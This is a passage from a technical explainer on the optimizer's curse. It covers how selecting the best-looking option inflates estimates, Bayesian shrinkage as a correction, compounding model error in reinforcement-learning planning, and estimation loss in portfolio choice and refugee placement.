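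Regret follows a different pattern. It is zero when the options' true values are equal, peaks when they are a little less than one standard deviation apart, and then falls. The agent often picks the wrong option when the values are close, but loses little by it, and the larger losses possible when the values are far apart rarely happen. Equal true values are therefore the most harmless case for an agent that cares about what it obtains, although Smith and Winkler call them the worst possible case in a sense, because even perfect estimates couldn't tell the options apart.

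### Errors that the options share

Estimates often share errors. An oil company comparing several ways to develop a field may base all its estimates on the same figure for the amount of oil, and if that figure is too high, so are the estimates.

Shared errors reduce the average disappointment. In an example from Smith and Winkler, two options have the same true value, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount, say 1. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the higher estimate exceeds the true value by 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 on average. If the errors are always the same, both estimates are too high half the time and too low the other half, so the average disappointment is zero. If the errors are always opposite, one estimate is always too high, so the average disappointment is 1.

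If the errors are normal and the options are equally good, a correlation of ρ between every pair of errors multiplies the expected disappointment by √(1 − ρ). For three options and a correlation of 0.5, the disappointment falls from 0.85 to 0.60. The shared part of the error moves all the estimates together, so it doesn't affect which is highest. It can still mislead the oil company about whether to develop the field at all, because the value of not developing it doesn't depend on the same figure.

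### Options that differ in accuracy

When some estimates are more accurate than others, an agent that trusts them all equally tends to choose options with noisy estimates, and can end up with a worse option as a result. The agent can correct for this by combining each estimate with a prior over the true values.

Suppose true values come from a normal distribution with mean m and variance σ², and an estimate v equals the true value μ plus a normal error with variance τ². By Bayes' rule, the posterior density of μ is proportional to the prior density times the probability density of seeing v:

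$$p(\mu \mid v) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{(\mu-m)^2}{2\sigma^2} - \frac{(v-\mu)^2}{2\tau^2}\right).$$

The exponent is a quadratic in μ, so the posterior is also normal, and its mean is the value of μ at which the exponent is highest. Setting the derivative to zero gives (μ − m)/σ² = (v − μ)/τ², and solving for μ gives the posterior mean:

$$E[\mu \mid v] = \frac{\tau^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}\,m + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}\,v.$$

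Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls every estimate towards the prior mean. *Bayes Estimates for the Linear Model* (Lindley and Smith, 1972) derives such an average, with weights inversely proportional to the variances, and points out that the most extreme estimates move furthest. If an estimate has a known bias, the agent subtracts the bias from v before taking the average.

Suppose true values come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Option A has an estimate of 1.0, with an error standard deviation of 0.5. Option B has an estimate of 3.0, with an error standard deviation of 3. The weight on A's estimate is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, so A's posterior mean is 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.8. The weight on B's estimate is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, so B's posterior mean is 0.1 × 3.0 = 0.3.

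An agent that takes the estimates at face value chooses B. It expects 3.0 and gets 0.3 on average, when it could have had 0.8. Its disappointment is 2.7 and its regret is 0.5. B turns out better than A about 32% of the time, so a single outcome wouldn't show that the choice was a mistake.

If both errors had the same deviation, both estimates would have the same weight and B would stay ahead. With a common prior and equally accurate estimates, shrinkage lowers what the agent expects to get from its choice but doesn't alter the choice. When accuracy differs, as it often does between a familiar option and a speculative one, shrinkage can change which option the agent chooses.

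### Estimating the prior from the options themselves

A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. The label on each box equals the number of coins plus a random error, which is the difference between two rolls of a die. For the first box the die has one side, so there is no error, and the label is 50. For the other nine it has twenty sides, and their labels are 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. The commenter advises against taking the box marked 60, because the highest of nine noisy labels probably has an unusually large error. All nine noisy boxes held 45 coins, so someone who chose the box marked 60 would have received 15 fewer coins than its label indicated and 5 fewer than the first box held.

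The commenter gave only a rule of thumb, but the labels contain enough information to apply the shrinkage formula. The nine noisy labels average 48.6 and have a variance of about 71.5. The dice alone would produce a variance of 66.5, which leaves only about 5 for real differences between the boxes. The weight on each label is therefore about 5/71.5, or 0.07, and the estimate for the box marked 60 shrinks to about 49.4 coins, just below the certain 50. Nine labels are too few to estimate a variance well, but the calculation shows how to estimate a prior from a group of similar options. Smith and Winkler's hierarchical models use the same idea, treating the mean of the prior as uncertain too and using the estimates to help determine it.

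### Why removing a bias can make choices worse

Correcting known biases without shrinking the estimates can lower the value an agent obtains. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö construct a case with twenty options of two types. For ten of them, the true values vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 4, and the estimates are 2 too high on average, with errors that have a standard deviation of 1. For the other ten, the true values have a standard deviation of 1, and the estimates are 0.1 too high on average, but their errors have a standard deviation of 10.

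The best option is probably one of the first ten, but the highest estimate more often belongs to one of the others, because their estimates are so noisy. Subtracting the biases takes 2 points off the accurate estimates and almost nothing off the noisy ones, so the agent chooses a noisy option even more often, and the average true value of its choice falls by about 0.4. Shrinkage avoids this problem because, after the biases are subtracted, it keeps about 94% of each accurate estimate and only 1% of each noisy one.

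### Choosing by posterior means

An agent that ranks options by their posterior means, and expects to get the posterior mean of the one it picks, has no expected disappointment if its prior is right. The proof is short. Write h(a) for the posterior mean of option a given all the estimates, and let â now be the option with the highest h. Once the estimates are in, the choice of â is settled. The average true value of that option, over everything the agent still doesn't know, is h(â) by definition. So for any given set of estimates

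$$E[h(\hat a) - f(\hat a) \mid \text{estimates}] = h(\hat a) - h(\hat a) = 0,$$

and averaging over all possible sets of estimates still gives zero. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö prove this without assuming normal distributions or unbiased estimates.

Smith and Winkler explain the difference as one of "proper conditioning". The original estimates are unbiased given the true values, which the agent doesn't know when it chooses, and selecting the highest estimate introduces bias. The posterior means remain unbiased after that selection because they are conditioned on the estimates, which the agent does know.

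The agent also obtains at least as much on average as it would by taking the estimates at face value. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) proves this with the same step. Let j be the option with the highest raw estimate. Given the estimates, the true value of â averages h(â) and that of j averages h(j). Since â has the highest h, h(â) is at least as high as h(j). In the example of A and B, the true value of the face-value choice is 0.5 lower on average.

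An agent with a very wide prior barely shrinks its estimates, so it practically takes them at face value, but it still escapes the curse if the prior is right. The true values are then far apart, so the errors have little effect on which estimate is highest. Suppose there are three options, estimated with errors that have a standard deviation of 1, and their true values come from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The expected disappointment from taking the estimates at face value is then 0.85/√(σ² + 1), which is 0.85 when σ is 0, 0.60 when it is 1, and 0.08 when it is 10.

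The result also holds only on average over true values drawn from the prior. If σ is 1, the agent halves every estimate, but when all three options are worth 0, it still expects 0.42 too much. Underestimates in cases where the true values are higher offset this. If the prior is wrong, these errors no longer cancel out. In the simulations in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026), for example, a simple form of shrinkage performed worse as the average true effect moved away from the prior mean.

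An agent can also split its data to get an unbiased estimate of its choice's value without a prior. It chooses the option that looks best in one part and estimates that option's value from the other. The errors in the second part had no influence on the choice, so they still average zero. This removes the agent's expected disappointment, but it may choose worse because it has less data to choose with, which would increase its regret. Skipping the split is also risky. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model used both to choose a policy and to evaluate it predicts a gain although no policy produces one.

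### How much of a real overrun comes from selection

An option can disappoint because the agent's estimates are too optimistic in general, or because the agent selects the options whose estimates happen to be too optimistic. These two causes are easy to confuse. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö tried to separate them using 5,610 highway projects that California's Department of Transportation put out to tender between 2000 and 2014. The department usually took the lowest bid, which served as its estimate of the project's cost. The winning bids totalled $24.88 billion and the final costs $27.65 billion, an overrun of $2.77 billion, or 11%.

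Nobody knows what the losing contractors would have ended up charging, which makes the effect of selection hard to measure. But 131 projects had only one bid, so the department had nothing to select from, and any average overrun on these projects must have come from systematic bias. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö used them to estimate the bias and the spread of the errors, then calculated how much overrun selection would produce in the other projects. They attribute about 67% of the total overrun to selection and 24% to systematic bias, and leave 9% unexplained.

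These shares are imprecise. The 95% interval for systematic bias runs from 0 to 45%, and the method assumes that bids made without competition have the same kind of errors as bids made with it. Selection is still the larger source, with an interval of 49% to 82%. An analyst who looked only at the winning bids would see that costs overran on average and attribute the whole overrun to the contractors' optimism. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö conclude that penalties for optimistic bids may do relatively little to reduce overruns.

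### Decision trees

The same overestimate arises when an agent adds up the value of many small decisions. In 2026, Gelman described a decision tree in which chance first puts the agent in one of several situations, and the agent then chooses between two options with uncertain payoffs. To value the whole tree, an analyst might estimate both payoffs in each situation, take the higher estimate, and average the results over the situations. "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees", a 2007 paper by Gelman, Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu, showed that this method is biased and proposed a hierarchical Bayesian correction. They worked independently of Smith and Winkler, who had proposed the same kind of correction a year earlier.

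Averaging over more situations doesn't help, because the overestimates don't cancel out. Suppose a decision tree has a hundred equally likely situations, each with two options worth 0 whose estimates have independent unit errors. The analyst overestimates the value of each situation by 0.56 on average, and so values the whole tree at about 0.56 when it is worth 0. That figure varies randomly by only about 0.08, so repeating the study with fresh data would give nearly the same wrong answer.

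## How does the loss grow when the agent plans many steps ahead?

An agent that plans several steps ahead predicts the result of each action from the predicted result of the one before. Errors in early predictions carry over into later ones, so a model that is nearly right about each step can be badly wrong about the whole plan. Most of the theory on this comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how agents learn to collect rewards over time.

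### Policies and discounting

The standard framework is the Markov decision process. At each step, the agent is in some state and picks an action. It then receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on its current state and action. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. Choosing a policy is like choosing a single action from a very long list. With only ten states and two actions, there are 2^10 = 1,024 policies.

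Suppose each reward lies between 0 and 1. The agent values a policy by its expected total reward, but counts later rewards for less:

$$V = E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where r_t is the reward *t* steps from now and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% as much as one today. The most an agent can collect is 1 at every step, which adds up to 1/(1 − γ), or 100. This number also serves as the agent's effective horizon, which is roughly how many steps ahead still matter to it.

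### How errors add up along a plan

Suppose that for every state and action, the agent's estimated probabilities for the next state are within total variation distance ε of the true ones. Its forecast of its state is then off by at most ε after one step, 2ε after two, and Hε after H steps, up to a maximum of 1.

*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) applies this to an agent that simulates H steps and then scores the final state. If the scoring error is at most *s*, the estimated value of each candidate action is off by at most Hε + *s*, so regret is at most twice that, by the same proof as the 2*e* ceiling. With ε = 0.01, a 20-step simulation can add up to 0.4 to the regret, when the final reward is at most 1. The agent has no regret if the best candidate beats the second best by more than this full regret bound. An agent that predicts the final reward directly, with an error of at most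 *w*, has a regret of at most 2*w* regardless of the number of steps. This helps only if *w* is small, and a distant reward may be hard to predict directly.

An agent that collects rewards along the way is exposed to the accumulated error at every step. If its forecast is off by *tε* after *t* steps, the error in its estimate of a policy's value is at most

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, t\varepsilon = \frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

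This is the simulation lemma for an agent that knows the rewards. It goes back to *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002). *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the bound grows with the square of the effective horizon. A horizon ten times as long gives the agent ten times as much reward to collect and about ten times as much accumulated error at a typical step.

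Adding up the errors in this way overstates the damage. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain that the usual proof lets the model misplace a fresh ε of probability at every step, which soon amounts to more probability than there is. They track the overlap between the true and estimated forecasts instead, which is the sum over all states of the smaller of the two probabilities. The overlap starts at 1, and each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − ε of it. After *t* steps, the forecast is therefore off by at most 1 − (1 − ε)^t. With ε = 0.01, that is 0.63 after 100 steps, where simple addition gives 1. Putting this into the sum gives a smaller bound on the error in a policy's value:

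$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big[1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\big] = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

Lobel and Parr also show that no smaller bound is possible. In their example, an agent is in a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, but its model wrongly includes a chance ε at each step of falling into a state that gives no reward. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the agent estimates the value of its state as 91, when the true value is 100.

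### The most an agent can lose

Regret is at most twice the largest error in the value of any policy. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, had already used the smaller bound to prove that an agent with per-step error ε loses at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma} - \frac{2}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)} = \frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma\varepsilon)}.$$

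The proof also covers environments in which the probabilities depend on everything that has happened so far. The bound is tight within a factor of 2, because in one constructed case the agent's loss is at least half the bound.

In a version of their example, a machine earns its owner 1 a day for as long as it works. Each day, the owner runs it in either a safe mode, which never breaks it, or a risky mode, which breaks it permanently with probability 0.002. The owner believes that both modes break it with probability 0.001, so each estimate is off by 0.001. Since the modes look equally good, the owner may well choose the risky one every day. With γ = 0.99, the machine is worth about 83.5 that way instead of 100. The owner underrates the safe mode and overrates the risky one, as with the bets on a biased coin.

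The table gives the loss in this example for errors of different sizes, next to the two upper bounds on regret. In each case γ is 0.99, so the agent can earn at most 100.

| Error per step, ε | Twice the simulation lemma | Bound from Tětek and colleagues | Loss in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.98 | 1.96 | 1.94 |
| 0.001 | 19.8 | 18.0 | 16.5 |
| 0.01 | 198 | 99.5 | 66.4 |
| 0.1 | 1,980 | 182 | 95.2 |

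An agent can lose about a sixth of everything it could earn if its error is one part in a thousand per step, and two-thirds if the error is one part in a hundred. Above an error of about 0.0101, even the tighter bound exceeds 100, so it does not rule out any loss. In general, the bound is informative only if γε is smaller than 1 − γ, so the error per step must be smaller than about one divided by the effective horizon.

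The same error does more harm over a longer horizon. With ε = 0.001, the bound on the loss is 1.8% of the attainable reward when γ is 0.9, 18% when γ is 0.99, and almost all of it when γ is 0.999.

Errors about rewards are much less harmful than errors about what happens next. Tětek and colleagues prove that an agent that misjudges every reward by up to ε loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), and that this bound is exact. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the maximum loss is 0.2, compared with 18 for errors in the transition probabilities. A misjudged reward affects the agent's estimate only at the step where it occurs, while a misjudged transition affects its forecasts for every later step. But the result requires the error to be small in every situation, and a proxy utility may be far off in some of them.

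The bounds for probabilities have a similar requirement, because ε must cover every state and action, including ones the agent has never tried. A learned model is usually most accurate where it has the most data. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a second version of the simulation lemma that replaces the worst-case error with the average error on the data and adds a term for how much the agent's policy differs from the one that collected the data. This term can be large, because an agent usually builds a model to find a better policy than the one it has been following.

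Tětek and colleagues also find that if an agent optimises perfectly, being able to rewrite its own decision rule does not increase its maximum loss from wrong beliefs.

### Random errors

The errors on the machine's two modes happen to go in exactly the wrong directions. Random errors might instead cancel out over a long plan. Tětek and colleagues study an agent whose probabilities are each too high or too low by ε, with the direction decided by a separate coin flip for every possible history. In their example, one action always keeps the rewards coming and the other ends them with probability ε.

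They calculate an expected loss of

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon/8)}.$$

With γ = 0.99, this loss is about 1.2 for ε = 0.001 and 11.0 for ε = 0.01. Both values are much smaller than the worst case, but they grow with the horizon in the same way.

The errors don't cancel because the optimizer's curse applies to whole plans too, and the agent chooses among a huge number of possible futures. In the proof, the agent takes the harmful action with probability at least 1/8 at each step, which is where the 8 in the formula comes from.

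Random errors can cause a loss this large but don't necessarily do so. The proof covers only the one constructed environment, although the theorem's wording suggests that every agent with random errors loses this amount.

### Does planning harder help?

An agent with an accurate model never does worse by considering more policies or looking further ahead, apart from the extra computation, but an agent with an inaccurate model may. Considering more policies is a form of optimisation pressure that gives the agent more chances to find a policy that looks good only because of the model's errors. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call this "planner overfitting", by analogy with a statistical model that fits the noise in its data.

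They prove a bound for an agent that considers only a restricted set of policies, Π. Let π\* be the best policy of all, and ρ the best policy in Π, both judged by the true probabilities P. The agent takes the policy in Π that looks best under its estimate Q. Its regret is at most

$$\big[V_P(\pi^*) - V_P(\rho)\big] + 2\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\big|V_P(\pi)-V_Q(\pi)\big|.$$

The first term is the utility the agent loses by restricting itself to Π. Adding policies to Π can only reduce this loss, because the best policy in a larger set is at least as good. The second term is the 2*e* bound applied to the policies in Π, which can only increase as Π grows, because a new policy may have a larger error than any before. An agent with a poor model may therefore have a smaller upper bound on its regret if it considers fewer policies. This doesn't prove that its actual regret is lower, since that may be far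 below the bound in both cases.

### How the planning horizon limits the policies

An agent can restrict the set of policies it chooses from, without listing them, by planning with a discount factor γ smaller than the one in its real objective. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, count the policies that could be optimal for some set of transition probabilities when the rewards are fixed and known. With γ = 0, the agent considers only the immediate reward, so only one policy can be optimal (unless there are ties). They prove that the number never falls as γ rises. With ten states and two actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 policies can be optimal when γ is close enough to 1, provided the best available reward is not the same in every state.

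The number of policies that could be optimal never falls as the horizon grows, because any policy that could be optimal at a short horizon could also be optimal at a longer one. The proof starts with a policy that is optimal in some world when γ is 0.9. It then slows that world down, so that at each step the agent stays where it is with probability 10/11 and otherwise moves as before. Every policy's value in the slower world with γ = 0.99 is exactly ten times its value in the original world with γ = 0.9, so the same policy is still optimal.

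Suppose an agent chooses between two jobs. Job A pays 0.6 today and job B pays 0.5. After today, each job pays a constant daily amount. The agent's real discount factor is 0.99, so a difference of 0.01 in later daily pay is worth 99 × 0.01 = 0.99 to it, far more than the 0.1 difference in today's pay. The agent's estimate of this difference in daily pay has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.01.

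In some cases, both jobs pay the same from tomorrow, so A is better by 0.1. In others, B pays 0.05 more each day from tomorrow, so B is better by 4.85. The agent can plan with different discount factors.

| Discount factor used for planning | Wrong choice when later pay is equal | Wrong choice when B pays more later | Average regret if both cases are equally common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | always | 2.43 |
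| 0.9 | 13% | almost never | 0.007 |
| 0.99 | 46% | almost never | 0.023 |

An agent that plans with its real discount factor multiplies a tiny error in later pay by 99, so it chooses almost at random when the jobs' later pay is equal. With a discount factor of 0.9, it multiplies the error by only 9 but still notices a real difference of 0.05. Ignoring the future altogether is by far the worst option here, so shortening the horizon too much can lose far more than not shortening it at all.

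### Experiments on small random problems

Jiang and colleagues tested the effect on 1,000 randomly generated problems, each with ten states and two actions. For each state and action, they picked five states at random as possible next states and gave them random probabilities. They drew the average rewards at random between 0 and 1, and set the real discount factor to 0.99.

Arumugam and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2018 with problems of the same kind. They generated 1,000 datasets for each of four sizes: 5, 10, 20 and 50 trajectories. Each trajectory began in a random state and had ten steps with random actions. The agent estimated the transition probabilities and rewards from the averages in its data, then found the best policy for that model using a planning discount factor between 0 and 0.99. They measured this policy's loss in the true problem, always with the real discount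 factor of 0.99.

The loss was lowest at an intermediate planning discount factor, and higher when the agent planned with a much shorter or longer horizon. The best planning discount factor was higher when the agent had more data.

In another test, Jiang and colleagues gave the agent the correct rewards and between 2 and 20 samples of each state and action. As the planning horizon grew, the chosen policy's value kept rising in the agent's own model, while its true value rose and then fell. An agent that checked its plans only against its model would have judged each longer horizon better, even when its true results got worse.

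These random problems probably favour short planning. Each action can lead to half of the states, so after a few steps the agent could be almost anywhere. Its first action therefore has little influence on distant rewards, and the agent loses little by ignoring them. In a maze with a single reward at the exit, however, a short horizon could leave the agent with no reason to move towards the exit.

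### How well the theory explains the experiments

Jiang and colleagues prove a bound that depends on the planning discount factor γ and on *n*, the number of samples of each state and action. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a real discount factor of γ_e, the loss is at most

$$\left[\frac{1}{1-\gamma_e} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right] + \frac{2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}},$$

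except with probability δ. Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and |Π_γ| is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ. The first part is the difference between the real effective horizon and the one used for planning, and it shrinks as γ approaches γ_e. The second part grows with γ and shrinks with more data, so the bound correctly predicts that agents with more data should plan further ahead.

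The bound is far above the measured losses. Fifty trajectories of ten steps give about 25 samples per state and action. With that many samples and δ = 0.05, the bound is lowest at γ = 0, and even there it guarantees only that the loss is below 99.7 out of a possible 100. For one of their problems, Jiang and colleagues plot losses between 0 and 5, and an intermediate γ gives the lowest loss. Arumugam and colleagues calculate that the bound favours planning over the full horizon only above about 900,000 samples. The theory correctly predicts the direction of the effect, but an agent can't use it to choose a horizon.

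Most of the increase in Jiang and colleagues' bound comes from errors accumulating over time, although they emphasise the number of policies. Raising the number of policies from one to all 1,024 increases the second part by only 43%, because the number appears inside a logarithm and a square root. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the factor in front by 100. The number of policies may also grow slowly with γ in practice. When Arumugam and colleagues estimated it by drawing transition probabilities at random, their fitted curve rose from 1 policy at γ = 0 to only about 20 at 0.99. So these experiments are good evidence that looking too far ahead with a poor model does harm, but weaker evidence that the harm comes from having more policies to choose from.

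### Restricting the policy directly

Arumugam and colleagues tried two other restrictions. In the first, the agent plans as if a fraction η of its actions will be random. This discourages plans that depend on a precise sequence of predicted events. If η is 0.2, for example, the chance of ten steps in a row without a random action is only 11%, so a plan that needs all ten to go exactly right is no longer attractive.

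On the same random problems, the loss was again U-shaped, this time in η, and the best η fell as the data grew. The curves were almost a mirror image of those for the planning horizon, and Arumugam and colleagues suggest that the two methods may work in the same way. Random actions make distant states harder to predict, so distant rewards influence the plan less. If the two methods do work in the same way, this experiment doesn't separate the effect of policy choice from that of the horizon either.

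Their other test comes closer to separating them. Lunar Lander is a computer game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft gently on a target. Arumugam and colleagues collected 40,000 episodes of 200 steps each and trained a small neural network to predict the game's next state. They then trained a second network, the policy, to do well in the predicted game, and tested it in the real one. They varied the policy network's size from 1 to 2,000 hidden units (the units between a network's input and output), since a larger network can represent more complicated policies.

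Averaged over 40 runs, performance in the predicted game kept improving as the policy network grew, but performance in the real game began to fall after about 250 hidden units. The researchers varied the policy's size but not the planning horizon, so error accumulating over a longer horizon can't explain the decline. However, the experiment used a single game and one small predictive model, and changing a network's size affects how it learns as well as which policies it can represent. It is an early demonstration of the effect, and the turning point of 250 units applies only to this set-up.

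### Choosing how far to plan

The best planning horizon depends on the accuracy of the agent's model, which a good prior can improve without more data. In *POMRL*, Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022) studied an agent that faces a series of related problems and uses the earlier ones to build a prior for the next. In a test with ten states and two actions, they mixed the agent's estimated probabilities with a correct prior, the true average over the related problems. With the same number of samples, giving more weight to this prior lowered the loss and raised the best planning discount factor. An agent that has to learn its prior from a few earlier problems would gain less than one given the correct prior.

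*On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) finds support for the idea that a shorter planning horizon can help, especially when the agent sees only part of the current state. *Certified World Models* (Wang, 2026) calculates how far ahead models with built-in symmetries can predict reliably. It is a single-author preprint with small-scale tests, and it reports no benefit for short-horizon control and does not measure the utility lost by planning.

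When a model is accurate in some states and wrong in others, no single planning horizon suits the whole problem. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Wu et al., 2019) lets the horizon vary from state to state. The agent compares the model's predictions with what happened, and learns how much error will build up over the next *h* steps from each state. It then averages value estimates made with different numbers of simulated steps, weighting each in proportion to exp(−error/τ), where τ controls how strongly errors count. With τ = 1, an estimate with an accumulated error of 2 gets about one-seventh of the weight of an estimate with no error. An estimate with zero simulated steps relies entirely on values learned from experience.

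They illustrate this with a maze of four rooms in which the agent's model is perfect in three rooms and completely wrong in the fourth. A method with a fixed number of simulated steps failed because its value estimates grew without limit. The adaptive agent simulated many steps in the three good rooms and few in the bad one, and did better than both the fixed method and an agent with no model. However, the adaptive agent must experience a room to learn that the model is wrong there, so it has no reliable warning about places it has not visited.

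## How large is the loss in simulations with data?

To measure an agent's loss in a simulation, the researcher shows the agent only a sample from the ideal distribution. The agent takes the action that looks best on that sample. The researcher then scores the action under the ideal distribution and averages the result over many samples.

*Debiasing In-Sample Policy Performance for Small-Data, Large-Scale Optimization* (Gupta, Huang and Rusmevichientong, 2021) simulates an agent that can accept or reject each of 100 options. Fourteen are worth 1 each and the other 86 are worth −1 each, but the agent doesn't know which are which. It gets three measurements of every option, with normally distributed errors of variance 2, and accepts the options whose average measurement is positive.

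Over a million runs, the accepted options had an average estimated total of 18.36 and an average true total of 2.97, so the average disappointment was 15.39. An agent that knew the true values would have accepted only the good options and obtained 14, so the average regret was 11.03. The agent typically accepted 12 or 13 of the good options, but also 9 or 10 of the bad ones, because there were many more bad options than good ones. If it had known that only 14% of the options were good, its best policy would have been to accept those whose measurements averaged above about 0.6, which would have obtained about 7.5.

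Simulations of investment portfolios usually measure regret. In recent work on placing refugees, the main question has been disappointment.

### Regret in portfolio choice

In mean–variance optimisation, which Harry Markowitz proposed in 1952, an investor wants a high expected return and a low variance. Suppose the investor puts a fraction *w* of their money in a risky asset and the rest in cash. The value of this portfolio is

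$$C(w) = w\mu - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,w^2\sigma^2,$$

where μ is the asset's expected return above cash, σ² is the variance of its return, and λ is how strongly the investor dislikes risk. C is called the certainty equivalent, because it is the sure return above cash that the investor would value as much as the risky portfolio. In these units, regret is called the certainty-equivalent loss.

The best holding is μ/(λσ²). Suppose the investor knows σ² but estimates μ with an error of *e*. The holding is then off by e/(λσ²), and because C is a parabola in *w*, the loss is λσ²/2 times the square of that, or e²/(2λσ²). If the investor estimates μ by averaging T months of returns, e² has an average of σ²/T. The variance cancels, and the expected loss is 1/(2λT). With N assets it is

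$$\text{expected regret} = \frac{N}{2\lambda T}.$$

The formula also holds for correlated assets, because the investor can regroup them into uncorrelated portfolios. *Optimal Portfolio Choice with Parameter Uncertainty* (Kan and Zhou, 2007) derives the expected loss for the harder case where the investor must also estimate the variances of the assets' returns and their covariances, which measure how the returns move together.

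The table shows results for ten assets and λ = 3. The best portfolio has a monthly Sharpe ratio (expected return above cash divided by standard deviation) of 0.2, so the attainable certainty equivalent is 0.67% a month. The last column assumes normally distributed returns.

| Months of data | Promised | Obtained | Regret, covariances known | Regret, covariances estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3.44% | −2.11% | 2.78% | 5.65% |
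| 120 | 2.06% | −0.72% | 1.39% | 1.98% |
| 240 | 1.36% | −0.03% | 0.69% | 0.84% |
| 600 | 0.94% | 0.39% | 0.28% | 0.31% |
| 1,200 | 0.81% | 0.53% | 0.14% | 0.15% |

With ten years of data, the investor would do better to leave everything in cash. Even when the covariances are known, the optimised portfolio is worth more than cash only with at least about 21 years of data. With known covariances, the expected disappointment is twice the expected regret, because on average the promised value is N/(2λT) above the best achievable value and the obtained value is the same amount below it.

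Estimating the covariances adds about 40% to the loss when there are ten assets and ten years of data. With 50 assets and the same Sharpe ratio, it makes the loss almost six times as large, because 120 months of returns contain little information about the assets' 1,225 correlations.

In *The Effect of Errors in Means, Variances, and Covariances on Optimal Portfolio Choice* (1993), Vijay Chopra and William Ziemba changed the expected returns, variances and covariances used for ten US stocks by random percentages. They then measured the certainty-equivalent loss for an investor who could not sell short (bet on a price falling). At a moderate tolerance for risk, errors in expected returns caused about 11 times as much loss as errors of the same percentage in variances, and more than 20 times as much as errors in covariances.

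Expected returns are also much harder to estimate than variances. If an asset has a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.1, the standard error of its estimated mean return after ten years of data is about 91% of the true mean. The standard error of its estimated variance is about 13% of the true variance. But Chopra and Ziemba used only ten stocks, so their result doesn't show that errors in covariances are harmless in a large portfolio.

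Michaud (1989) argued in *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma* that mean–variance optimisation tends to maximise the effects of errors in its inputs. He wrote that, without constraints, it can do worse than investing the same amount in every asset. He still thought it better than many ad hoc methods at using information and respecting a client's constraints.

In *Are Optimizers Error Maximizers?* (2006), Mark Kritzman dismissed the charge of "error maximization" as hype. He argued that errors change an investor's holdings most when assets are close substitutes, and that swapping one such asset for another has little effect on the portfolio's return. Michaud (2019) defended his original claim in a comment on the paper. The formula N/(2λT) partly supports both positions. The loss it gives doesn't depend on how similar the assets are, so very wrong holdings don't by themselves indicate a large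 loss. But the loss can still be large when an investor has many assets and little data.

Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal tested 14 portfolio optimisation methods on seven sets of real returns in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009), and none was consistently better than equal weighting. They also estimated, using calculations and simulations based on the US stock market, that an optimiser would need about 3,000 months of data to beat equal weighting with 25 assets and about 6,000 months with 50.

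The simple formula gives similar numbers. Suppose the best portfolio has a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.15, and an equal mix of the assets has 0.12. A portfolio with a Sharpe ratio of S is worth S²/(2λ) if the investor splits their money correctly between it and cash. Optimising is therefore better only if N/T is less than 0.15² − 0.12² = 0.0081. With 25 assets, the investor needs about 3,086 months of data, or 257 years. Equal weighting does well because it is close to the best portfolio and doesn't require estimating each asset's returns.

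In a reply, *In Defense of Optimization* (2010), Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington blamed the poor results on short samples of recent returns. When they estimated expected returns from longer samples, or made simple, plausible assumptions about them, optimised portfolios usually beat equal weighting. In *Markowitz Meets Talmud* (2011), Jun Tu and Guofu Zhou mixed equal weights with an optimised portfolio, and the mixture beat equal weighting in most of their tests. Both results fit the formula, since longer samples reduce the error in expected returns and mixing reduces its effect on the holdings.

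Tests on past returns are also less conclusive than simulations, because history provides only one sample. *Equity Optimization Issues V*, a paper from Michaud's firm New Frontier Advisors, warns that such results depend on the period tested and recommends simulation instead.

### A predicted gain where none is possible

Resettlement agencies decide where refugees will live. An algorithm can predict each refugee's chance of finding work in each location, then choose the placements with the highest predicted total employment within each location's capacity. In *Improving Refugee Integration Through Data-Driven Algorithmic Assignment* (2018), Kirk Bansak, Jens Hainmueller and others used the same predictions to choose placements and to estimate how much employment would rise. Published estimates made this way for refugee matching put the rise at 22% to 75%.

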